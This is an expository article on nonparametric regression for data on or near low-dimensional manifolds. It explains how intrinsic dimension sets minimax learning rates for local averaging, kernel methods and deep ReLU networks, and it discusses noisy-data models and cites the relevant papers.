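# Learning from data near a low-dimensional manifold: how intrinsic dimension sets learning rates, and what changes when the data are noisy

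## Intrinsic dimension, manifolds and learning rates: the basic ideas

The intrinsic dimension of a data set, written d, is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. It can be much smaller than the ambient dimension, written D, which is the number of coordinates in each recorded item. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If a fixed camera photographs one cup on a turntable under fixed light, the angle of the turntable determines all of these numbers, so D is 150,528 and d is 1.

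The difference matters because the amount of data a learner needs can grow exponentially with dimension. Since the 2000s, statisticians have proved that many methods, including neural networks, can learn at a rate that depends on d rather than D if the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Real measurements contain noise, which pushes the data off any such surface, and the theory for noisy data is newer and less complete.

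### Regression and the classical rate

Most of this theory concerns regression, in which a learner receives n examples. Each example pairs an input X, which is a point with D coordinates between 0 and 1, with a numerical label Y. The label is the value of an unknown target function f₀ plus an error: Y = f₀(X) + ξ. The error ξ, called label noise, has mean zero and finite variance and is independent of X. For the cup, X could be the photograph and Y someone's rough estimate of how far the handle sticks out to one side.

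The learner uses the examples to produce a function f̂. We measure its expected squared error, E|f̂(X) − f₀(X)|², averaged over the random training examples and a new input X. This compares f̂ with f₀ rather than with the noisy label, so the error can shrink to zero even though nobody can predict the noise. The average also covers only inputs that occur, so a mistake in a region where no input ever falls does not add to the error. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that this is why the geometry of the data can affect the difficulty of the problem.

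Some restriction on f₀ is necessary, since otherwise its values between the examples could be anything. The usual one is Hölder smoothness with exponent s. For s up to 1, it requires |f₀(x) − f₀(z)| ≤ B‖x − z‖^s for some constant B, so when s = 1 the function is nowhere steeper than B. For larger s = q + r, where q is the largest whole number strictly below s, all partial derivatives up to order q must exist and be bounded, and those of order q must satisfy the same inequality with exponent r.

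How fast can the error fall? The minimax rate answers this for a whole class of functions at once. Each method has some function in the class on which it does worst, and the minimax rate belongs to the method whose worst case is least bad. Charles Stone found it in 1982 for functions of smoothness s, a result that *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) restates:

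expected squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+D))

This is a learning rate in the statistical sense, meaning a speed of convergence, not the step size of an optimiser.

*The Manifold-Index Model* (Wu and Maggioni, 2026) gives a short calculation that produces the formula. The value of f₀ at a point is estimated from the labels of all examples in a neighbourhood of width b. A suitable local fit misses f₀ by about b^s, which adds about b^(2s) to the squared error. If the inputs spread over the whole cube, about n·b^D of them fall in the neighbourhood, and averaging their label noise leaves a variance of about 1/(n·b^D). A wider neighbourhood lowers the variance but raises the bias. The squared bias and the variance are equal when b = n^(−1/(2s+D)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

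That shows that one method reaches the rate. To show that no method beats it, Jiao, Wu and colleagues use a standard construction. They divide the cube into m^D cells and place in each cell a bump that is either present or absent. Smoothness s allows a bump of width 1/m to be about m^(−s) high. Among the functions formed by these on-off patterns, one can pick exponentially many (in m^D) that differ pairwise by a squared error of about m^(−2s). One noisy example carries information of order m^(−2s) about which function is the true one, whereas identifying it takes information of order m^D. As long as n·m^(−2s) is well below m^D, every method will often pick the wrong function and incur a squared error of about m^(−2s). Setting n·m^(−2s) equal to m^D gives the same exponent as before. The argument also requires the inputs to have a density on the cube that is bounded away from zero, so that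 each of the m^D cells receives its share of the data. This condition turns out to be important.

### The curse of dimensionality

With D = 20, s = 1 and all constants set to one, the rate is n^(−2/22) = n^(−1/11), so a squared error of 0.01 requires 100^11 = 10^22 examples. If the dimension were 4 instead of 20, the rate would be n^(−1/3), and 100^3 = 10^6 examples would be enough. The difference comes from the number of neighbourhoods. A squared error of 0.01 requires neighbourhoods of width 0.1 with 100 examples in each, and a unit cube contains 10^20 of these neighbourhoods in 20 dimensions but only 10^4 in four.

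The million examples that suffice in four dimensions would leave an error of about 0.28 in twenty dimensions. Collecting more data helps little there, since halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data at D = 20, compared with eight times as much at d = 4. Richard Bellman called this kind of problem the curse of dimensionality.

*Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. With 150,528 coordinates, s = 1 and the same target error, the required number of examples has more than 150,000 digits. Yet the winner of the 2017 ImageNet contest left the correct label out of its top five guesses for just 2.25% of images. This does not contradict the formula, because the formula describes a worst case for regression and ImageNet is a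 classification task. But the comparison suggests that "all functions of smoothness s on the whole cube" is a far wider class than the problems image classifiers face.

One way to get a faster rate is to assume that f₀ is smoother. Only the ratio D/s enters the exponent, so a function of smoothness 5 in 20 dimensions is as easy to learn as one of smoothness 1 in four. But requiring smoothness to grow with the number of coordinates is a strong assumption. One can instead assume that f₀ has a simple form, such as a sum of functions of one coordinate each, or a function of a single weighted sum of the coordinates. Assumptions on the distribution of the inputs offer another way around the curse of dimensionality, because the lower bound applies only when the inputs fill the cube. Low intrinsic dimension is an assumption of this kind. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression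 on Approximate Manifolds*, list such assumptions as a separate option. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* overlooks them when it describes structural assumptions on the regression function as the only way around the curse.

The constant in an error bound also matters. A full bound has the form C·n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where C may depend on D. Suppose a theorem gives the exponent for d = 4 in the example above, but with C = 2^20, about a million. It then takes about 10^24 examples to bring the bound down to 0.01, more than the 10^22 required at the twenty-dimensional rate with a constant of one.

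This worry is realistic, since Jiao, Shen and colleagues found factors of the form a^D, with a at least 2, throughout the earlier work on approximation by deep networks. In a typical genomic data set they cite, with 20,531 coordinates and 801 samples, even 2^D has more than 6,000 digits. They also report that Ghorbani and co-authors objected in 2020 to one well-known bound for deep networks because, in additive models, the proof requires a sample size of order D^D before the bound holds, which is about 10^26 for D = 20. The bound that Jiao, Shen and colleagues prove for data exactly on a manifold is linear in D but still has a factor exponential in d.

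These constants are all in upper bounds. If a constant is huge, the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes, but the method may still do well. Wu and Maggioni count exponential constants as part of the curse of dimensionality, and add computing time as a further difficulty. Many theorems describe the empirical risk minimiser, the member of a model class with the smallest training error, and assume that we have already found it.

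### Manifolds, reach and tubes

A manifold of dimension d is a curved set that looks flat at small scales, so d coordinates are enough to describe any small piece of it. A bent wire in a room has d = 1, in a surrounding space of dimension D = 3, and the surface of the Earth has d = 2. No single flat map can cover the Earth without a tear, but several overlapping maps can. Each local map is called a chart, and a compatible collection of charts that covers the manifold is called an atlas. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sphere covered by six hemispheres, each flattened onto a coordinate plane.

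The photographs of the turning cup also form a manifold, a closed loop in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If the camera can move up and down as well, the loop widens into a surface and d becomes 2.

At each point, a manifold has d tangential directions, which run along it, and D − d normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. The wire has one tangential direction and two normal ones. For the cup, the tangential direction is the pattern of pixel changes that a slight turn of the table produces. Random speckle from the camera's sensor points almost entirely in normal directions because there are far more of them.

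The projection π(x) of a point x is the point of the manifold nearest to x. It may not be unique. For example, the centre of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle. The reach of a manifold, usually written τ, is the largest number such that every point at a distance less than τ from the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is therefore its radius.

The reach can be small because the manifold bends sharply or because it has a bottleneck, where two parts of it come close together without touching. For example, a hairpin whose straight legs are 2 millimetres apart has a reach of at most 1 millimetre. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) proves that one of these two causes always determines the reach, and *The bottleneck degree of algebraic varieties* (2019) gives the reach as the smaller of the minimal radius of curvature and half the width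 of the narrowest bottleneck.

The reach τ also bounds how far the manifold can depart from flat at small scales. Herbert Federer proved that if a and b are two points on the manifold, the distance from b to the tangent plane at a is at most ‖a − b‖²/(2τ). If the reach is 1 and b is within 0.1 of a, then b is at most 0.005 from the plane.

All points within a distance r of the manifold form a tube, like the plastic insulation around a wire. If r is smaller than the reach, each point x in the tube has a unique nearest point π(x) on the manifold, and the displacement x − π(x) is normal to the manifold at π(x). The points that share a nearest point form a normal fibre, which is a ball of dimension D − d. For the insulated wire, this is the disc exposed by cutting straight across the cable.

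Some low-dimensional sets, such as fractals, are too jagged to be manifolds, but a cruder notion of dimension, the Minkowski dimension, still applies to them. If N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that covers a set, its Minkowski dimension is the limit of log N(ε)/log(1/ε) as ε goes to zero. A wire needs about 1/ε balls and a sheet of paper about 1/ε², so their dimensions are 1 and 2. For a smooth, compact manifold, the Minkowski dimension equals the manifold's dimension d. A tube has Minkowski dimension D, the dimension of the full space, even if it is thin enough to look like a curve. This is because it contains a small solid ball of the full space, and covering a solid ball of radius a takes at least (a/ε)^D balls of radius ε.

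### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. It underlies manifold learning, a family of methods for finding curved structure that classical tools such as principal component analysis would miss because they look for flat subspaces. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) attribute such structure mainly to physical constraints. Their examples are the sounds of speech and images of solid objects under varying light and camera position. They also cite a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which lie close to a two-dimensional surface (a Klein bottle) in nine-dimensional space.

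Another common argument is that pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture. This means that images occupy a tiny part of the space, but a tiny part can still have full dimension. Measured dimensions are more direct evidence. Jiao, Shen and colleagues quote estimates between 9 and 43 for three standard image collections.

Fefferman and colleagues turned the hypothesis into something that an algorithm can test. One fixes a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and a tolerance ε for the mean squared distance between data and manifold. The algorithm then reports one of two findings, and with high probability the finding is true:

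- a manifold exists with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C whose mean squared distance from the data is at most Cε;
- no manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ comes within ε/C.

Here C is a constant that depends only on d. Because of this constant, both statements can hold at once, in which case either answer is correct. Without the limits on volume and reach, every data set would pass the test, because a long enough and tightly folded curve can come close to every point of the cube.

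The number of samples required depends on d, V, τ, ε and the desired confidence, but not on D, and the result holds even in infinitely many dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that a finite sample is enough to decide the question, up to the grey zone. However, the number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with the number of samples, so the algorithm cannot be run in practice on a data set of ordinary size.

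A single manifold may also be the wrong model for real data. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) takes up an observation by Gilad Lerman and collaborators that such data are more likely to fit several manifolds than one.

### On the manifold, near it, or all around it

"On or near" covers three mathematical models, which differ in the size of the off-manifold noise, meaning the displacement of the inputs away from the manifold. Off-manifold noise, such as sensor speckle in the photograph of the cup, is separate from label noise, such as a careless guess about the handle.

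In the simplest model, every input lies exactly on the manifold. Nearly all the cells in the lower-bound argument are then empty, so a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+d)) may be possible. For d = 4, this means 10^6 examples instead of 10^22. The question is whether a learner given only the examples, with no description of the manifold, can reach this rate, and how large a network and how much computation it needs.

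With some noise, the inputs fill a tube around the manifold. The tube may be thinner than the finest detail the learner can resolve, or its radius may shrink as n grows. Jiao, Shen and colleagues impose a condition of this kind, tying the radius to how accurately their network approximates the target. Such a tube has Minkowski dimension D, but it still resembles a d-dimensional set at the scales the learner uses. How thin must the tube be, and does the rate still depend on D at all?

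Taking more photographs, however, does not reduce the speckle in each one. In the model with non-decaying noise, the tube's radius stays fixed as n grows. Learners resolve finer detail with more data, so a tube that is thin relative to that detail at a thousand examples may be thick at a billion. Once it is thick, a small ball around a typical input holds about n·b^D examples, as in the full cube, and, as Wu and Maggioni note, the spread of the inputs inside the ball no longer shows which directions are tangential. The lower-bound construction also fits inside the tube, so smoothness of the target alone cannot restore the exponent with d. The remaining questions are which further property of the target function could restore it, and whether an algorithm can exploit that property without being told where the manifold is.

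## How local averaging and kernel methods learn at the intrinsic rate

When every input lies exactly on a manifold of dimension d, some of the oldest methods in statistics reach the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) from n examples with almost no modification, even without a description of the manifold. They predict the value at a point from the labels of nearby examples, and far more examples are nearby when the data lie on the manifold than when they fill the surrounding space.

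### Counting the examples in a ball

If a ball in the full D-dimensional space is centred on a point of the manifold and has a small radius b, the part of the manifold inside it is nearly a flat d-dimensional disc with volume proportional to b^d. If the n inputs are spread over the manifold without large gaps or concentrations, the ball contains about n·b^d of them. It would contain only about n·b^D if the inputs filled a D-dimensional cube.

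The rest of the calculation is the same as for the cube, with d in place of D. The squared bias of a local fit, about b^(2s), equals its variance, now about 1/(n·b^d), when

b = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

In the earlier example with D = 20, d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples, the ball has radius 0.1 and holds 10^6 · 0.1^4 = 100 examples. If the data filled the cube, the expected number of examples in the same ball would be 10^(−14). The photographs of the turning cup have 150,528 coordinates, but that number does not enter the calculation. With d = 1, a thousand photographs are enough for the same squared error of about 0.01, because b is again 0.1 and the ball still holds 100 photographs.

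The learner also doesn't need to know the manifold. The ball uses straight-line distance between coordinates, which at small scales is almost the same as distance along the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, for example, two points 0.1 apart in a straight line are 0.10004 apart along the arc. A learner that could measure distances along the manifold would therefore pick nearly the same neighbours.

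This works only if the ball is small compared with the reach. On the hairpin whose legs are 2 millimetres apart, a ball of radius 3 millimetres around a point on one leg also takes in examples from the other leg. If the target is smooth only along the wire, its values there may be quite different. More data solve this problem, because b shrinks as n grows. (With off-manifold noise there is also a lower limit, since the count n·b^d fails once b is smaller than the thickness of the noise.)

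### Local polynomials and nearest neighbours

For s up to 1, the local fit can be a plain average of the labels in the ball. To benefit from a smoother target, one fits a polynomial to the nearby examples by least squares and evaluates it at the centre. Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, analysed this method for data on a manifold. They began with linear fits and a target with bounded second derivatives (s = 2). If the window has width h, the bias at an interior point is proportional to h² and the variance to 1/(n·h^d), and the best width gives a squared error of order n^(−4/(4+d)). For a target with p bounded derivatives, polynomials of degree p − 1 give n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

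The polynomial is a function of all D coordinates, as if the data filled the space. Bickel and Li describe their point as mainly philosophical: "We can unwittingly take advantage of low dimensional structure without knowing it." They also call their calculations semi-heuristic, and they hold D fixed while n grows. Holding D fixed matters for data like the photographs of the cup, where a linear fit has 150,529 coefficients, which 100 neighbouring photographs cannot determine uniquely.

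The best width does depend on d, so Bickel and Li estimate d from the data, use the estimate to list candidate widths, and choose among them by a form of cross-validation, which approximates the error on examples left out of the fit. They tried this on 200 examples whose three coordinates were all functions of a single variable. The estimated dimension was 1.023, and the fit in three coordinates did almost as well as a fit that used the single variable directly. They did not prove that this way of choosing the width attains the rate.

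Nearest-neighbour regression averages the labels of the k examples closest to the point, fixing k instead of the width. The radius of the ball that contains them is about (k/n)^(1/d), so it adjusts to the dimension automatically. For s = 1, the squared bias is about (k/n)^(2/d) and the variance is about 1/k. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved a bound of this form that holds at all points simultaneously with high probability.

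The dimension in this theorem describes how the probability in a small ball falls as the ball shrinks. Roughly, the data have dimension d near x if multiplying the radius of a ball around x by ε < 1 multiplies its probability by at least a constant times ε^d. This definition covers manifolds, mixtures of several manifolds, and sparse data in which each input has at most d non-zero coordinates. It is local, so d can differ between regions.

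Kpotufe's rule for choosing k at a given point does not require d and uses only distances that the learner can measure. As k increases, 1/k falls and the squared distance from the point to its k-th neighbour rises. The rule picks the k at which the squared distance roughly equals 1/k times a factor that allows for the label noise. Cross-validation can estimate the average error over all inputs, but it cannot reliably estimate the error at one particular point. Estimating d first would require the exact value to achieve the optimal rate, and Kpotufe knew of no finite-sample guarantee for that.

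With a million examples and this factor set to one, the rule gives k = 100 where the data are four-dimensional, because the hundredth neighbour is about 0.1 away. Where the data lie along a curve, the hundredth neighbour is only 0.0001 away, so the rule gives a larger k of 10,000. The ten-thousandth neighbour is 0.01 away, and the squared error is about 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Kpotufe proved that the rule nearly attains the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) at every point, where d is the local dimension at that point.

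The number of coordinates, D, still affects how much data these theorems require. Kpotufe's bound for a given k applies only if k is at least ln(2n) times a measure of the complexity of the set of balls, which can be as large as D + 1. For D = 20 and a million examples, the minimum k can therefore be about 300, more than the ideal value of 100. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves the same rate on manifolds, up to logarithms, but requires k to be at least 256·D times further logarithmic factors. Both requirements grow only linearly in D, so more data is needed before the faster rate applies, but the curse of dimensionality does not return.

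Kpotufe's rule also assumes that s = 1. According to *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026), Kpotufe and Garg removed this restriction in 2013 with a kernel-weighted average that adapts to both local smoothness and local dimension. Their method chooses the width with a rule of the kind Oleg Lepski introduced, which widens the window until estimates from different widths disagree by more than label noise would explain.

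### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a single function f to all the data. With a Gaussian kernel, f is a weighted sum of terms exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/γ²), one for each training input xᵢ, where γ is the kernel's width. The weights minimise the mean squared training error plus a penalty λ‖f‖², and the norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that vary sharply over distances shorter than γ.

Hamm and Steinwart (2020), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, showed that this method also attains the intrinsic rate, up to logarithmic factors. They make no assumption that the data lie on a manifold. In their theorem, d is the Minkowski dimension of the set that contains the data, so it covers fractals such as the Lorenz attractor, a set of dimension about 2 that comes from a simple model of atmospheric convection. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their error bound is

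λ·γ^(−D) + γ^(2s) + 1/(n·γ^d).

The last two terms are the squared bias and variance from the counting argument, with γ in place of b, so the best width is again n^(−1/(2s+d)). The ambient dimension appears in the first term, which comes from the penalty. A small enough λ keeps this term from slowing the rate, and as long as λ is a fixed power of n, reducing it raises the variance term only by a constant factor. In the example with D = 20 and d = 4, λ must be at most n^(−22/6), or 10^(−22) for a million examples.

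An earlier bound for Gaussian kernels on manifolds, which Hamm and Steinwart quote, had the exponent s/(8s + 4d), apart from logarithms. For s = 1 and d = 4, this is 1/24, compared with 1/3 in the new theorem. But the logarithmic factor in the new theorem is large. In general it is (log n)^(D+1), which is about 10^24 for D = 20 and a million examples. On a smooth compact manifold it falls to (log n)^(d+1), or about 500,000 for d = 4, which is still too large for the bound to guarantee anything at this sample size.

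The learner can choose γ and λ without knowing s or d. Hamm and Steinwart split the data in two, fit the first half with each pair of values from a grid, and keep the pair with the smallest error on the second half. They proved that this attains the same rate if d is at least 1. A held-out sample is enough because their theorem concerns the error averaged over all inputs, whereas Kpotufe's concerns the error at each point.

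Computation is another obstacle, since a million examples produce a kernel matrix with 10^12 entries. Hamm and Steinwart (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Adaptive Partitioning for Kernel Methods*, divide the data into cells and fit each cell separately. Each new cell centre is the training input farthest from the centres chosen so far, and every example joins the cell of its nearest centre. The rate stays the same if the cells are not too small relative to γ. With d = 4, s = 1 and evenly spread data, this allows almost n^(2/3) cells, or 10,000 for a million examples. The proof needs slightly stronger assumptions than before, including a lower limit on the probability in each small ball.

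They also tested the effect of D directly on 64 public data sets from the UCI repository. To each they added up to 50 coordinates, each the sine of a random weighted sum of the original ones, and then applied a random rotation to the whole space. This raises D but leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged. The test error stayed about the same for a clear majority of the data sets. It rose at first and then levelled off for several others, and grew significantly for a few, including one on chess and one on the stability of electrical grids. The added coordinates contain no noise of their own, so the experiment supports the theory only for data exactly on a low-dimensional set.

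### When the kernel stays fixed

In these theorems the kernel becomes narrower as n grows. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, studies a fixed kernel K and compares two notions of dimension. One is the Minkowski dimension measured with the distance the kernel defines, √(K(x,x) + K(z,z) − 2K(x,z)). When x and z are close, this distance is proportional to ordinary distance for a Gaussian kernel, so the dimension is the usual one. For the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖), it is proportional to the square root of ordinary distance, which doubles the dimension.

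The other notion is an effective dimension, which depends on how well a few functions can approximate the kernel. Each input x defines a function K(x,·). Suppose we approximate all of these functions by weighted sums of m fixed functions, chosen to make the largest error, measured in the kernel's norm, as small as possible. If this error, w(m), falls like m^(−1/q), the effective dimension is q.

The effective dimension is never larger than the Minkowski dimension measured in the kernel's distance. If m balls of radius ε cover the data set, every K(x,·) is within ε of the kernel function at one of their centres, and the best weighted sum of these functions approximates it at least as well. The two dimensions are equal for the Laplace kernel on spheres and on ordinary regions with positive volume. For a sufficiently wide Gaussian kernel on a sphere, w(m) falls exponentially, so the effective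 dimension is zero however many dimensions the sphere has.

The Minkowski and effective dimensions also seem to differ on fractals. For the Laplace kernel on the Menger sponge, a cube with holes at every scale, the Minkowski dimension in the kernel's distance is 5.45, while Takhanov estimates numerically that the effective dimension is at most about 4.25. The corresponding values for the Cantor set are much closer, 1.26 and 1.24.

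Takhanov proves that the error exceeds that of the best function with norm at most 1 by at most about n^(−(2+q)/(2+2q)), where q is the effective dimension. This bound ranges from 1/n when q = 0 to nearly 1/√n when q is large. The difference on the Menger sponge therefore has little effect, changing the exponent only from 0.58 to 0.60.

For the Gaussian kernel, the theorem gives a rate near 1/n regardless of the dimension of the sphere. This is consistent with the minimax rate because the excess error leaves out the distance between the best allowed function and the true target. All functions with finite norm under a Gaussian kernel are infinitely differentiable, so a target with only s derivatives is generally not among them. Hamm and Steinwart approach such a target by shrinking γ and λ as n grows. The variance then depends on how many balls of radius γ are needed to cover the data, which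 the ordinary Minkowski dimension measures.

So the effective dimension determines the bound when the kernel is fixed and the target has small norm. When we know only that the target has smoothness s, the ordinary Minkowski dimension determines the guaranteed rate. Takhanov's experiments on spheres tested the simplest version of the first case, in which the target was zero everywhere and the labels were pure noise. The error fell at close to the predicted rates.

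### Why no method can do better

Knowing the manifold in advance would not improve the exponent. Kpotufe proved this for s = 1 by placing the bumps of the classical lower bound on the data set itself. The bumps' centres are at least r apart and together cover the set, which takes about r^(−d) of them. Each bump has width and height proportional to r and points either up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs gives a function of bounded slope, and as before the learner must work out which pattern is true.

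Each bump contains about n·r^d examples. If the label noise has variance 1, the average of their labels has a standard error of 1/√(n·r^d), which equals the bump's height r when r = n^(−1/(2+d)). At this size, every method gets the direction of a fixed share of the bumps wrong on average, so the squared error is about r² = n^(−2/(2+d)). With a million examples and d = 4, there are about 10,000 bumps of height 0.1, and each contains about 100 examples, whose average label has a standard error of 0.1. For other values of s, the same argument with bumps of height r^s gives a squared error of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

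The argument assumes that when a ball shrinks by a factor ε, its probability under the input distribution shrinks by ε^d, up to constants in both directions. If small balls could hold much less probability than this, mistakes there would hardly affect the average error. If they could hold much more, the learner might have enough examples to identify the bumps. For example, if all the inputs on a four-dimensional manifold fall on one curve, the rate is n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/3). Kpotufe's lower bound applies to each distribution that satisfies the assumption, so even a learner that knows the exact input distribution cannot improve the exponent, though it might improve the constant.

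When d is a whole number, Hamm and Steinwart give a shorter argument that works for any s. They spread the inputs evenly over a d-dimensional face of the cube, so Stone's classical bound applies directly. (Nakada and Imaizumi also prove a lower bound in their work on deep networks.) When d is fractional, this argument gives only the exponent with d rounded down, but Hamm and Steinwart conjecture that the true exponent contains d itself. Kpotufe's theorem allows fractional d, so it already gives the conjectured exponent for s = 1 on fractals that carry a distribution satisfying the two-sided condition.

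## How deep networks reach the intrinsic rate when data lie exactly on a manifold

A deep network is one formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to all the examples together. It doesn't store the examples, as nearest-neighbour and kernel methods do. If the data lie exactly on a d-dimensional manifold, the best-fitting network of a suitable size still reaches the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

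Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the one before. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units in its largest layer. In a fully connected network, every unit takes inputs from the whole previous layer. In a sparse network, most of these connections have weight zero.

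### Balancing network size against sample size

Jiao, Wu and colleagues split the error of a trained network into three parts. The approximation error is the gap between the target and the best network in the class, the statistical error comes from having a finite sample, and the optimisation error arises when training misses the best fit. The theorems on manifolds mostly set the optimisation error to zero by assuming an exact empirical risk minimiser, so they don't address whether training finds such a network.

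To bound the approximation error, we divide the manifold into cells of width h. On each cell, a polynomial that matches the target's derivatives has an error of about h^s, so an error of ε requires h = ε^(1/s). A d-dimensional manifold has about h^(−d) = ε^(−d/s) such cells, and each needs a fixed number of coefficients, so the network needs about ε^(−d/s) weights. With d = 4, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 weights, whereas the same error on the full cube with D = 20 would require about 10^20.

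The statistical error depends on how many different functions the class contains. Among M candidates, label noise makes some wrong ones fit better than the right one by chance, which costs about log M/n in squared error. A network class is infinite, but one can round each weight to about log(1/ε) digits and change the output by no more than ε. With W weights, log M is then about W·log(1/ε), apart from factors that depend on the depth. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combine the two parts in a proof of a few lines. Without constants, their bound is

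expected squared error ≲ ε² + ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε)/n.

Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms are equal when ε = n^(−s/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With a million examples, d = 4 and s = 1, ε is 0.1, the network has 10,000 weights, and each term is 0.01. This is the same calculation as for local averaging, with the number of weights in place of the number of balls. There are 100 examples per weight, as there were per ball.

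The remaining task is to show that networks of this size exist. The cells' locations in D-dimensional space are unknown, and a ReLU network can only add, scale and replace negative values with zero.

### Flat patches on a manifold

Chen and colleagues cover the manifold with balls smaller than its reach. Inside each ball the manifold is nearly flat, so the tangent plane at the centre supplies d coordinates for the points nearby. Their network then works in four steps:

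1. For each patch, it projects the input onto the tangent plane. This is a linear map, so a single layer computes it exactly.
2. It computes the squared distance from the input to the centre of each patch, and converts this into a number close to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it.
3. It evaluates local polynomials in the d tangent coordinates.
4. It multiplies the results of the second and third steps and adds up the products.

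Three of the steps involve squares or products, which ReLUs cannot compute exactly. Multiplication reduces to squaring, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, Dmitry Yarotsky used a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the tent repeatedly to its own output produces sawtooth functions, with twice as many teeth each time. Subtracting the first sawtooth divided by 4 from x, then the second divided by 16, and so on, gives after m rounds a function with 2^m straight pieces that differs from x² by at most 4^(−(m+1)). Ten rounds give 1,024 pieces and an error below 0.0000003. Each layer needs only a few units, and the depth needs to grow only like log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε.

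The whole network has at most about

ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε) + D·log(1/ε) + D·log D

weights, up to constants and smaller factors. The ambient dimension is added instead of appearing in the exponent because only the first two steps use all D coordinates. With D = 20, d = 4, s = 1, ε = 0.1 and the constants set to one, the first term is about 23,000 and the other two together about 106. For the photographs of the turning cup, where D = 150,528 and d = 1, the first term is 23 and the others come to about 2.1 million. Almost all of that network's weights would serve to read in the pixels.

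With a depth of order log n and a width of about n^(d/(2s+d)), the resulting bound on the squared error is n^(−2s/(2s+d))·log³n.

Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, independently reached the same count of ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε) non-zero weights. He writes a function f on a patch of the manifold as the composition f = (f∘γ^(−1))∘γ, where γ maps each point of the patch to its d local coordinates. The early layers can approximate γ, and the later layers can approximate f∘γ^(−1), which has only d variables. All weights stay between −1 and 1, which Schmidt-Hieber considers closer to practice because trained weights usually stay near their small starting values.

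The two constructions use different coordinates. Schmidt-Hieber allows γ to be any smooth map, so the network must approximate it as a function of D variables. If γ has smoothness g, this takes about ε^(−D/g) weights, which is no more than ε^(−d/s) only if g is at least sD/d. This minimum is 5 for D = 20, d = 4 and s = 1, but 150,528 for the photographs of the cup. Chen and colleagues point out this requirement and avoid it by using linear projections. An infinitely smooth manifold meets it, though the constants can then depend on the size of the high derivatives.

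### Cubes over a rough set

A fractal has no tangent planes, so Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use cubes instead of flat patches. They require only that the set containing the data has Minkowski dimension below d. One of their examples is the Koch curve, a line in the plane that zigzags at every scale. Covering the curve with balls takes four times as many when the balls are a third of the size, so its dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26.

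Covering such a set takes at most about h^(−d) cubes of side h. Each cube has a small sub-network that approximates the target's polynomial on the cube and falls to zero just outside it. These sub-networks are hard to combine because neighbouring ones overlap at the edges, and Nakada and Imaizumi report that joining them naively would make the depth grow without limit.

They sort the cubes into families in which any two cubes are at least h apart. The sub-networks within a family then don't overlap, so the network can add their outputs. It then takes the maximum of the families' sums. This works if the target is positive, which adding a constant can ensure. On any cube, the cube's own sub-network gives nearly the right value, and the neighbouring cubes' sub-networks give at most about that value because they are fading out there. The maximum is therefore nearly right everywhere on the set.

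On a regular grid, 2^D families are enough, because two different cubes whose positions have the same parity along every axis have at least one cube between them. Finding the maximum of 2^D numbers by comparing them in pairs takes D rounds. This fits the theorem's depth limit, which stays fixed as n grows but contains the term 6D. The limit is about 150 layers for D = 20 and s = 1, and about 900,000 for the photographs.

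With high probability, the resulting squared error is at most a constant times n^(−2s/(2s+d))·(1 + log n)². Nakada and Imaizumi also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than n^(−2s/(2s+d)) over all targets of smoothness s and all input distributions on sets of Minkowski dimension at most d. This lower bound is for the worst case over both targets and distributions, whereas Kpotufe's lower bound for s = 1 holds for each suitable distribution separately.

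Nakada and Imaizumi tested the theory with three experiments. In the first, they placed inputs uniformly on spheres of dimension d = 4, 16, 64 or 100 in a space of dimension D = 128, and trained four-layer networks on between 100 and 1,000 examples. The error was lower for smaller d, and it fell faster with more examples for d = 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. These trends are in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment is limited as a test of the rate. The target was a sum of terms that each involve one or two coordinates, which can speed up learning at any d, and a tenfold range of sample sizes is too narrow to measure an exponent well.

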